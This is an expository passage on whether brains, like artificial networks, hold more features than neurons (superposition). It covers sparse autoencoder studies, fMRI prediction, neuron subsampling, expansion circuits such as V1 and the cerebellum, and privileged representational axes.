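Suppose a neuron in one system responds only to cats, and a neuron in another responds equally to cats, cars and dogs. If the three features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the two neurons have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58. For an equal mixture of n features, the correlation is 1/√n. Even two systems that mix features to the same degree can look different. If one pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, neurons that share one feature have a correlation of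 only 0.5.

Longon and colleagues tested this with toy networks that had to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two networks of each size from different random weights and compared which shared features each neuron carried. Almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. With 16 or 32 neurons, SAE latents matched much better across the two networks than neurons did. With 8 neurons, the latents matched worse, perhaps because each network had room for only a few features and often kept different ones.

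Replacing neurons with SAE latents improved the match between pairs of image classifiers in a late layer of ResNet-50 but worsened it in a middle layer. In a vision transformer, it improved the match in both layers tested. The difference between the ResNet-50 layers would make sense if later layers have more superposition. In the middle layer, the errors introduced by the SAEs may have outweighed any benefit.

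### Predicting the visual cortex from an image network

A linear regression can combine the neurons of an artificial network to predict a voxel, so it can undo a simple rotation, but it can't fully undo superposition. Suppose a voxel responds only to cats, and a network stores cats, cars and dogs on two neurons in the triangle arrangement. If the features are independent and vary equally, the best weighted sum of the neurons explains only two thirds of the variation in the voxel, a correlation of 0.82. An SAE that recovered the three features perfectly would raise the correlation to 1.

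Longon and colleagues tried this with fMRI data from four people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs three times. They used late layers of the two image classifiers to predict voxels in higher visual areas. In the first participant, SAE latents predicted the voxels better than the original neurons did, by 13.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and 3.5 per cent for ViT. Results for the other three participants were similar.

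This improvement supports the idea that the artificial networks contain superposition, but it could occur without any superposition in the brain. In the cat example, the voxel has only one feature. As Longon and colleagues note, the SAE might also have improved the prediction by computing something new from the network's activity rather than recovering features already there. They used SAEs with random weights to control for the larger number of predictors, but this control can't rule out that a trained SAE computes useful new properties.

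The researchers did not train SAEs on the voxels because they thought the available data were too limited for reliable results. Their comparisons between artificial networks gave another reason for caution. Linear regression usually predicted one network from another less accurately with latents in both than with neurons in both, probably because the errors of the two SAEs added up.

### Predicting responses to sentences

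SAE latents can also suggest what a voxel responds to, because many have short descriptions. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) applied this idea to fMRI data from eight people who heard each of 200 sentences three times. They ran the sentences through Gemma-2-2B and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of a sentence. For each voxel, one regression selected a few useful latents, and a second combined them with surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are.

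The best results came from a Matryoshka SAE with about 32,000 latents for a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. With an average of 18 latents per voxel, predictions were nearly as good as those from the whole residual stream. Adding the latents to surprisal didn't significantly improve predictions for voxels that responded most to difficult sentences, but it did improve them for voxels that responded to abstract or concrete content.

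The method selected a latent for descriptions of places and scenes, among others, for 156 of the 160 voxels that responded to abstract content, presumably because those voxels respond less to such descriptions. It also suggested that a group of voxels that earlier work had not explained responds to content about people.

A latent that predicts brain recordings well isn't necessarily a feature that the brain represents. Two other latents that often helped with prediction were active only on the first token of each sentence. Since the researchers averaged over tokens, these latents had higher values for shorter sentences and so effectively measured sentence length.

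Lepori and colleagues also found that the most general latents in the Matryoshka SAE best predicted brain activity. They see this as evidence of a deeper similarity between brains and language models than prediction accuracy alone would show. But part of the advantage may come from the experiment using only 200 sentences. A latent that is active in one sentence out of 1,000 has only an 18 per cent chance of being active in at least one of them. If it is active in only one, the regression can't both learn its effect and test it on a different sentence, so even a specific latent that matched a voxel perfectly could be useless for prediction in this experiment.

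### How recording only some neurons can create overlap

The dictionaries that are clearly overcomplete describe artificial networks:

| Study | What the method decomposed | Components | Overcomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | Responses of 449 or 159 neurons | Groups of images | Not a dictionary of features that add up |
| Zimnik and colleagues | Motor cortex recordings | 8, or 24 in a check | No |
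| Costa and colleagues | Light from dopamine axons over time | 1 or 2 kernels | No |
| *NLDisco* | Recordings from many neurons | Chosen by the user | It can be |
| Freeman and colleagues | 64 numbers inside POYO+ | 192 latents | Yes, for the model |
| Longon and colleagues | Layers of image classifiers | More latents than neurons | Yes, for the classifiers |
| Lepori and colleagues | 2,304 numbers inside Gemma-2-2B | About 16,400 or 32,000 latents | Yes, for the language model |

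Even if researchers found more features than recorded neurons in a brain area, they couldn't conclude that the area as a whole has more features than neurons. Recording only some of the neurons can make perpendicular directions overlap. Suppose an area has three neurons and three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.82 | 0 | 0.58 |
| car | −0.41 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
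| dog | −0.41 | −0.71 | 0.58 |

As before, the values are changes from a resting level. The three directions are perpendicular. For example, the dot product of cat and car is 0.82 × (−0.41) + 0 × 0.71 + 0.58 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. The area has as many neurons as features, and the features don't interfere.

Suppose an electrode detects only neurons 1 and 2. The directions become (0.82, 0), (−0.41, 0.71) and (−0.41, −0.71), which are 120 degrees apart and form the triangle arrangement again at a slightly smaller scale. If the features are sparse, dictionary learning could recover all three from the two neurons. The researchers would correctly report superposition in their sample, although the whole area has none.

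The same thing can happen in larger populations whose features are spread over many cells. Suppose an area has 1,000 neurons, and every feature changes every neuron's activity by the same amount, up or down. If the feature directions are perpendicular in the whole area, two of them typically overlap by about

√((1/M) × (1000 − M)/999)

in a random sample of M neurons, after we scale both directions to length 1. If the features really are in superposition, with independent random directions, the typical overlap in the sample is about 1/√M:

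| Neurons recorded | Perpendicular in the whole area | Random directions in the whole area |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 900 | 0.011 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.032 |

With 100 neurons, the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart, so researchers would have to record a large share of the area's neurons. This problem arises only when features are spread over several neurons. If each feature had its own neuron, recording fewer neurons would lose some features but would not make the others overlap.

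Even without noise, a small sample of neurons also limits how many features a program can separate. The second set of face-cell data has recordings from 159 neurons. If there were 10,000 possible features, the compressed sensing estimate, with its constant set to 1, implies that sparse coding could recover them only if about 26 or fewer were active at once.

### How much data a large dictionary needs

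Brain recordings also contain far fewer activity patterns than researchers usually use to train SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues trained their SAE for GPT-2 Small on about 24,000 tokens per latent. The recordings from 449 inferotemporal neurons cover 1,379 images, so an SAE with one latent per neuron would have about three images per latent. With four latents per neuron, it would have more latents than images and could give each image its own latent.

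A small set of images will also miss most rare features. If a feature is present in one image in 10,000, it has about a 13 per cent chance of appearing among 1,379 randomly chosen images. Experimenters can choose images that contain a particular feature, but only if they already know about it.

Noise makes the shortage worse. A neuron that fires nine spikes on average in response to an image often varies by about three spikes between presentations, so a feature that adds one spike would be hard to detect in a single presentation. Showing the image 36 times and averaging would reduce the typical error to half a spike, but the experimenter could have shown 35 other images instead of the repeats.

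Continuous recordings provide many more patterns, since activity can be measured several times a second. But successive measurements are similar, especially in calcium imaging, so ten times as many measurements provide less than ten times as much information. Researchers can also combine recordings from many animals, as they did for the POYO+ training data. But each animal has different neurons, so a model first has to convert the recordings into a common form, and an SAE trained on the result describes the model's activity instead of the neurons'.

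## Do brains hold more features than neurons?

Nobody has counted the features in a brain area, so researchers use anatomy, theory and indirect evidence to judge whether features outnumber neurons. An area may represent more features than it has neurons, as superposition requires. Or it may spread its input over many more neurons than it has input fibres, in which case the area itself would be an overcomplete dictionary, with its neurons corresponding to a sparse autoencoder's latents.

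### Circuits with more neurons than inputs

In 1997 Olshausen and Field proposed that V1 is a dictionary of this kind. They call a code overcomplete if it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions, or independent ways of varying. Rough anatomical estimates support the idea that V1 expands its input, which reaches it through relay cells in the thalamus. The mushroom body, where the fruit fly's Kenyon cells process smells, also has more neurons than inputs. So does the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement:

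| Circuit | Inputs | Receiving neurons | Neurons per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human V1, one hemisphere | 1–2 million relay cells | About 140 million | 70–140 |
| Fruit fly mushroom body, one side | About 150 neurons carrying some 50 types of signal | About 2,000 Kenyon cells | About 13 |
| Human cerebellum | About 200 million mossy fibres | 50–70 billion granule cells | 250–350 |

The ratio for V1 probably overstates the expansion. Some of its 140 million neurons are inhibitory, and many receive most of their input from other cortical cells. But even if only one in ten V1 neurons served as a dictionary element, there would still be 7 to 14 elements for each relay cell.

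If V1 uses an overcomplete sparse code, its cells should also respond nonlinearly to their inputs. Suppose two input fibres feed three V1 cells, whose preferred inputs lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees in the plane whose axes are the two fibres' activities. If each cell computed a weighted sum, an input of strength 1 at 30 degrees would produce responses of 0.87, 1 and 0.87. A sparse code needs only the middle cell to represent this input, so the other two stay silent. Their responses depend on whether another cell describes the input better, which a weighted sum can't reproduce. Olshausen and Field suggest that this could explain the weak nonlinearities of simple cells, the V1 cells that come closest to computing a weighted sum. Other mechanisms could produce similar nonlinearities, such as overall activity in the area reducing every cell's response.

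In the cerebellum and the mushroom body, the extra neurons probably help tell similar inputs apart. David Marr (1969) and James Albus (1971) proposed this for granule cells, each of which receives input from only about four mossy fibres. If a granule cell fires when at least three of its four inputs are active, and each input is active 10 per cent of the time, the cell fires for only 0.37 per cent of input patterns. Two patterns that share half of their active inputs then share only about 15 per cent of their active granule cells. Since only about four cells in a thousand fire for any one pattern, the circuit needs many cells to represent each pattern reliably.

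A downstream neuron can also learn more from an expanded code. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a unit that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of N inputs can learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for about 2N random patterns. That would be about 100 smells with the fly's 50 types of signal and about 4,000 with its 2,000 Kenyon cells, although noise and correlations between cells lower the real number. These benefits don't require each cell to have one meaning. Kenyon cells receive nearly random inputs, so one cell may respond to several unrelated smells even though the fly has plenty of Kenyon cells.

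### Why expansion doesn't settle the question

A brain area can have 100 neurons for every input fibre and still have fewer neurons than features, because a few fibres allow a very large number of features. Two fibres that are each either on or off allow 16 possible yes-or-no features, and five allow more than four billion. An area can use only a few of these, but cell counts don't show how many.

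The extra neurons could also carry duplicates of the same features. If V1 used 100 neurons for each feature, it would have room for 1.4 million features, about as many as the relay cells that send it input. The count also depends on whether vertical edges at different positions in the image are separate features. If they count as one feature, as in a channel of an image network, V1 has far fewer features.

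Face cells may be a case in which neurons outnumber features. Chang and Tsao, whose work Franke and colleagues cite in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, described the responses of face cells with about 50 shared axes, and the face patches have many more than 50 neurons. If a monkey could distinguish ten levels on each axis, 50 axes would be enough to represent 10⁵⁰ different faces. But the number of axes comes from the mathematical description of faces that Chang and Tsao chose, and the cells may carry features that this description leaves out.

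### Arguments for packing

Researchers were persuaded that language models use superposition because the models hold information about more things than they have neurons. This argument is much weaker for brains. Twenty features, each present or absent, are enough to distinguish a million images. Recognising individual people, places and words may take a separate feature for each, but even 100,000 such features would be few compared with the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cerebral cortex.

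The argument is stronger if we consider the inputs to a single neuron. In a model of rat cortex, each neuron receives about 20,000 synapses. If one such neuron needed access to 100,000 features, those features would have to share synapses. But nobody has shown that any neuron needs access to that many, and the brain could send different features to different neurons.

Packing is more plausible at bottlenecks. In each human eye, about 100 million light-sensitive cells send their signals through an optic nerve with about a million fibres. This compression doesn't by itself imply superposition, which would require the brain to recover more features from the nerve than the nerve has fibres. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so the retina can discard much of the repetition, and it also discards fine detail away from the centre of gaze.

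If Olshausen and Field are right, V1 works somewhat like an overcomplete dictionary. Its neurons would represent more features than its input has dimensions, so the directions of those features in the input must overlap. The optic nerve would carry the overlapping features, and V1 would separate them. Their account leaves open whether V1 also represents more features than it has neurons.

The fly's sense of smell has an even narrower bottleneck. Most smells activate several of the 50 types of signal, and most types respond to several smells. By the compressed sensing estimate, with its constant set to 1, 50 signals could carry 10,000 possible smells only if no more than about six were present at once. The estimate assumes that responses to different smells add up, but in real receptors they do so only roughly.

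Franke and colleagues suggest that two-sided tuning could also reduce the number of neurons the visual cortex needs. Suppose a neuron fires for a feature that appears in a third of images and otherwise stays at rest. If its response is perfectly reliable, it carries 0.92 bits of information per image. If it also drops below its resting rate for a second feature, which appears in a different third of the images, it carries 1.58 bits. When both features are rare, the second response almost doubles the information, though the total is small.

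This is the same arrangement as the opposite pair in the toy networks, and here too the two features may cancel if they appear together. Franke and colleagues present the gain in capacity as a hypothesis. They note that it depends on the features being common and independent, and that a high resting rate uses energy. Their recordings don't show that the area holds more features than neurons, since two-sided tuning also appears when two features share two neurons, as with the rotated cats and cars.

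### Tuning that recurs across individuals and networks

If neurons were arbitrary mixtures of features, two brains with the same features should mix them differently. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a test for this and applied it to image classifiers. They gradually rotated the activation space of one network and, at each step, matched its units with those of another. The match got steadily worse, including for networks that differed in starting weights, architecture or training images. Rotation preserves the distances between activity patterns, so the match should have stayed the same if the units mixed features arbitrarily.

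Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes between individual brains too, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. They report that these axes, which they call privileged, keep fewer neurons active, shorten the wiring to later stages and improve generalisation.

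In fMRI data, however, each axis is a voxel rather than a single cell. Two people's voxels could match because similar cells cluster in similar places, even if the individual cells had no close counterparts. There is less evidence from single cells. Zhou and Klindt's comparison of two macaques was inconclusive, and *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) cautions that strict one-to-one matching is likely to cause problems when researchers compare one model with several subjects.

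Language models show a weaker version of the effect. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the rotation test on the residual streams of 12 models:

| Compared with | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| fMRI voxels, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| fMRI voxels, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

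The numbers are average correlations between matched pairs. The differences are small, but the original axes did better with every model in all three comparisons. The best possible rotation did much better than the original axes, especially for matching other models. So the axes of the residual stream are not completely arbitrary, although no nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. Most of the effect developed during training. It may come from the training algorithm, which adjusts the size of the update for each weight separately. The original axes come much closer to the best possible rotation in perceptual cortex and image networks.

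These findings count against arbitrary rotation, but de Varda and colleagues point out that a privileged axis need not be monosemantic. Suppose two systems both store cat, car and dog on two neurons, using the same triangle of directions. Their neurons match perfectly, and rotating one system by 45 degrees lowers the best correlation between neurons to 0.71. The test therefore detects privileged axes, even though each system has three features on two neurons. A formula by Longon and colleagues gives a perfect match whenever two systems combine the same features in the same way (up to the order and sign of the neurons), whether or not the neurons are monosemantic.

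Superposition passes the test only if different systems arrive at similar mixtures. Longon and colleagues' toy networks didn't, because networks with different starting weights arranged the same features differently. But the features in those networks occurred independently, whereas in natural images some features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that how often features occur together affects which ones share a direction, so cats and cars could end up on the same neuron in many networks. Closely matching axes are therefore some evidence against random packing, but not against packing that depends on which features occur together.

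A mathematical explanation of privileged axes also doesn't require each neuron to respond to a single feature. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) considers two networks in which weighted sums plus constants can convert one network's activity into the other's in two successive layers. It proves that every neuron the task uses in the earlier layer must then have a counterpart in the other network, because a ReLU changes slope where its input crosses zero and a weighted sum can't remove this kink. If the task requires at least 600 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 60 per cent of the layer must have counterparts. The theorem doesn't restrict what those neurons respond to. A related result, that similarity at the output spreads back to earlier layers, assumes that the networks are about as small as the task allows. An area with 100 neurons per input may be larger than that.

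Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the axes help performance. They trained 180 image classifiers either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. Those trained to match were more accurate, whichever layer the researchers chose, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. However, their score for the match also depends on the overall geometry of the activity, so the networks trained to avoid a match may have done worse because they lost useful geometry as well as useful axes.

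### How brains and artificial networks differ

Even if artificial networks pack features, brains work under different constraints:

| Constraint | Brains | Artificial networks | Probable effect in brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Spike counts vary between trials | Usually no noise after training | More copies of each feature, less packing |
| Energy | Spikes and synaptic currents use a lot of it | Training usually ignores it, apart from penalties on weights or activations | Sparse activity; pure or mixed neurons, depending on the features |
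| Non-negative rates | Every neuron | Neurons with a ReLU or a similar function | Purer neurons under some conditions |
| Excitation and inhibition | Most neurons do only one | Any neuron can do both | Interference is harder to cancel |
| Dendrites | Branches can combine inputs nonlinearly | One weighted sum per neuron | More combinations per neuron, but still one output |
| Lifelong learning | New learning must not erase old | Training usually mixes all the data | Less overlap |

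Because neurons are noisy, it is useful for several of them to carry the same feature. If a neuron's noise is half as large as its signal, averaging 25 neurons with independent noise reduces the noise to a tenth of the signal, but those neurons could otherwise have carried 25 features. Averaging helps less if the neurons share some of their noise, as neighbouring cortical cells often do. Johnston and colleagues showed that neurons that respond to combinations of features can also protect against noise, but their scheme needs even more neurons, so it doesn't support packing in more features than neurons either.

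Noise can also make a network sparse. In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) trained networks to reconstruct small images from noisy versions. As the noise increased, the neurons' biases became more negative, so each neuron was off for most images. Many neurons became edge detectors like those in V1. The networks stayed sparse after Bricken gradually reduced the noise to zero. But the networks had 10,000 neurons for images of 3,072 numbers, so the experiment doesn't test whether noise prevents a network from packing features together when neurons are scarce.

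The effects of energy and non-negative firing rates are better understood mathematically, but the theorems that favour pure neurons, which each respond to one feature, depend on strong assumptions about the features. One comparison with neural recordings is consistent with these theorems. Neurons in MSTd, an area of the macaque cortex that responds to the visual motion caused by an animal's own movement, usually have one preferred direction of rotation. In *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, units in convolutional networks with a non-negativity constraint also tended to have one preferred direction, while several networks without the constraint had units with more than one.

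Subtraction is harder in brains because excitatory and inhibitory neurons are separate. To read "car" from the rotated neurons, a downstream cell has to subtract neuron 1's activity from neuron 2's. If neuron 1 is excitatory, its signal has to pass through an inhibitory cell to be subtracted. Cancelling interference between thousands of features would require many such indirect routes, with precise connections. Franke and colleagues cite anatomical studies in mice and flies that found inhibitory cells with very specific targets. The brain may therefore be able to do this to some extent, but nobody has shown that these cells cancel interference.

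Dendrites let one neuron detect several combinations of inputs. Somashekar and Bhalla (2025), in *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, calculated how often groups of neurons that are active together would connect to the same short stretch of dendrite by chance. The probability that a stretch receives at least one input from each of m groups is about

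(1 − e^(−pnZ/L))^m

where p is the probability that two neurons connect, n is the number of neurons in each group, Z is the length of the stretch and L is the total length of the dendrites. In their model of rat cortex, p is 0.2, n is 100, Z is 10 micrometres and L is 10 millimetres. For three groups the result is about 8 in a million. Since each neuron has about 1,000 such stretches, roughly 770 out of 100,000 neurons would have one. For four groups, about 15 neurons would.

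A neuron could use one of these stretches to detect a specific combination, like the cell that responds to a face to be remembered. If several stretches detected unrelated combinations, the neuron would be polysemantic, because they would all drive the same output. Dendrites therefore let a neuron compute more, but it is less clear that they let it transmit more features. The evidence is also theoretical, and the simulated neurons became selective only when background activity was low and the dendrites were strongly nonlinear.

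Animals also learn throughout their lives. When features share neurons, changing a connection for one feature can damage another. Bricken tested a sparse network inspired by the cerebellum on image categories introduced a few at a time, and it forgot less than an ordinary ReLU network. Each of its neurons still stored several patterns, so reducing forgetting requires limiting overlap but not giving every pattern its own neuron.

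Networks that learn more like the cortex may also have less overlap between their activity patterns. *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks* (Garagnani, 2024) describes simulations in which connections strengthened between neurons that were active together, and different items came to activate mostly separate groups of cells. Garagnani argues that such a network can hold two items in memory at once without confusing them, while standard networks can't because their activity patterns overlap. But overlap need not cause confusion if few features are active at once, as the toy networks showed.

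Noise, separate inhibition and lifelong learning make heavy packing of features a bigger problem for brains than for artificial networks. Much of the evidence comes from simulations and theory, and none of it sets a limit on the number of features per neuron.

### What measurement would decide the question

To show that a brain area holds more features than neurons, researchers would have to record nearly all its neurons, because feature directions that are perpendicular across the whole area can appear to overlap in a sample. They would also have to recover more features than the area has neurons, using a simple readout that still works on combinations of features it wasn't fitted to. To show that the brain uses these features, they would have to change the activity along a feature's direction and check that later areas or the animal's behaviour respond to that feature.

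We can't count a brain's features just by counting the dimensions that explain most of the variation in its activity. *Representation Biases* reports that artificial networks represent some features much more strongly than others, partly because the features differ in complexity. If brains do the same, this count would miss weakly represented features that the animal still uses.

A less complete experiment could look for interference between features. If the directions for "cat" and "car" both overlap with the direction for "fire engine", showing a cat and a car together should produce a false signal for fire engines. If the directions overlap randomly, the typical error should double when the number of active features rises from 4 to 16. If every feature had its own neurons, this error would not occur. Objects shown together also compete for attention and can suppress each other's responses,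 so researchers would have to show that the errors vary with the measured overlaps. A positive result would be good evidence that features share neurons, but not that there are more features than neurons.

The fly's mushroom body would be a practical place to start, because it has only about 2,000 Kenyon cells to record on each side of the brain. These cells send their signals through only a few dozen types of output neuron, so an experimenter might be able to decode many more features from the Kenyon cells than the fly uses at any one time.
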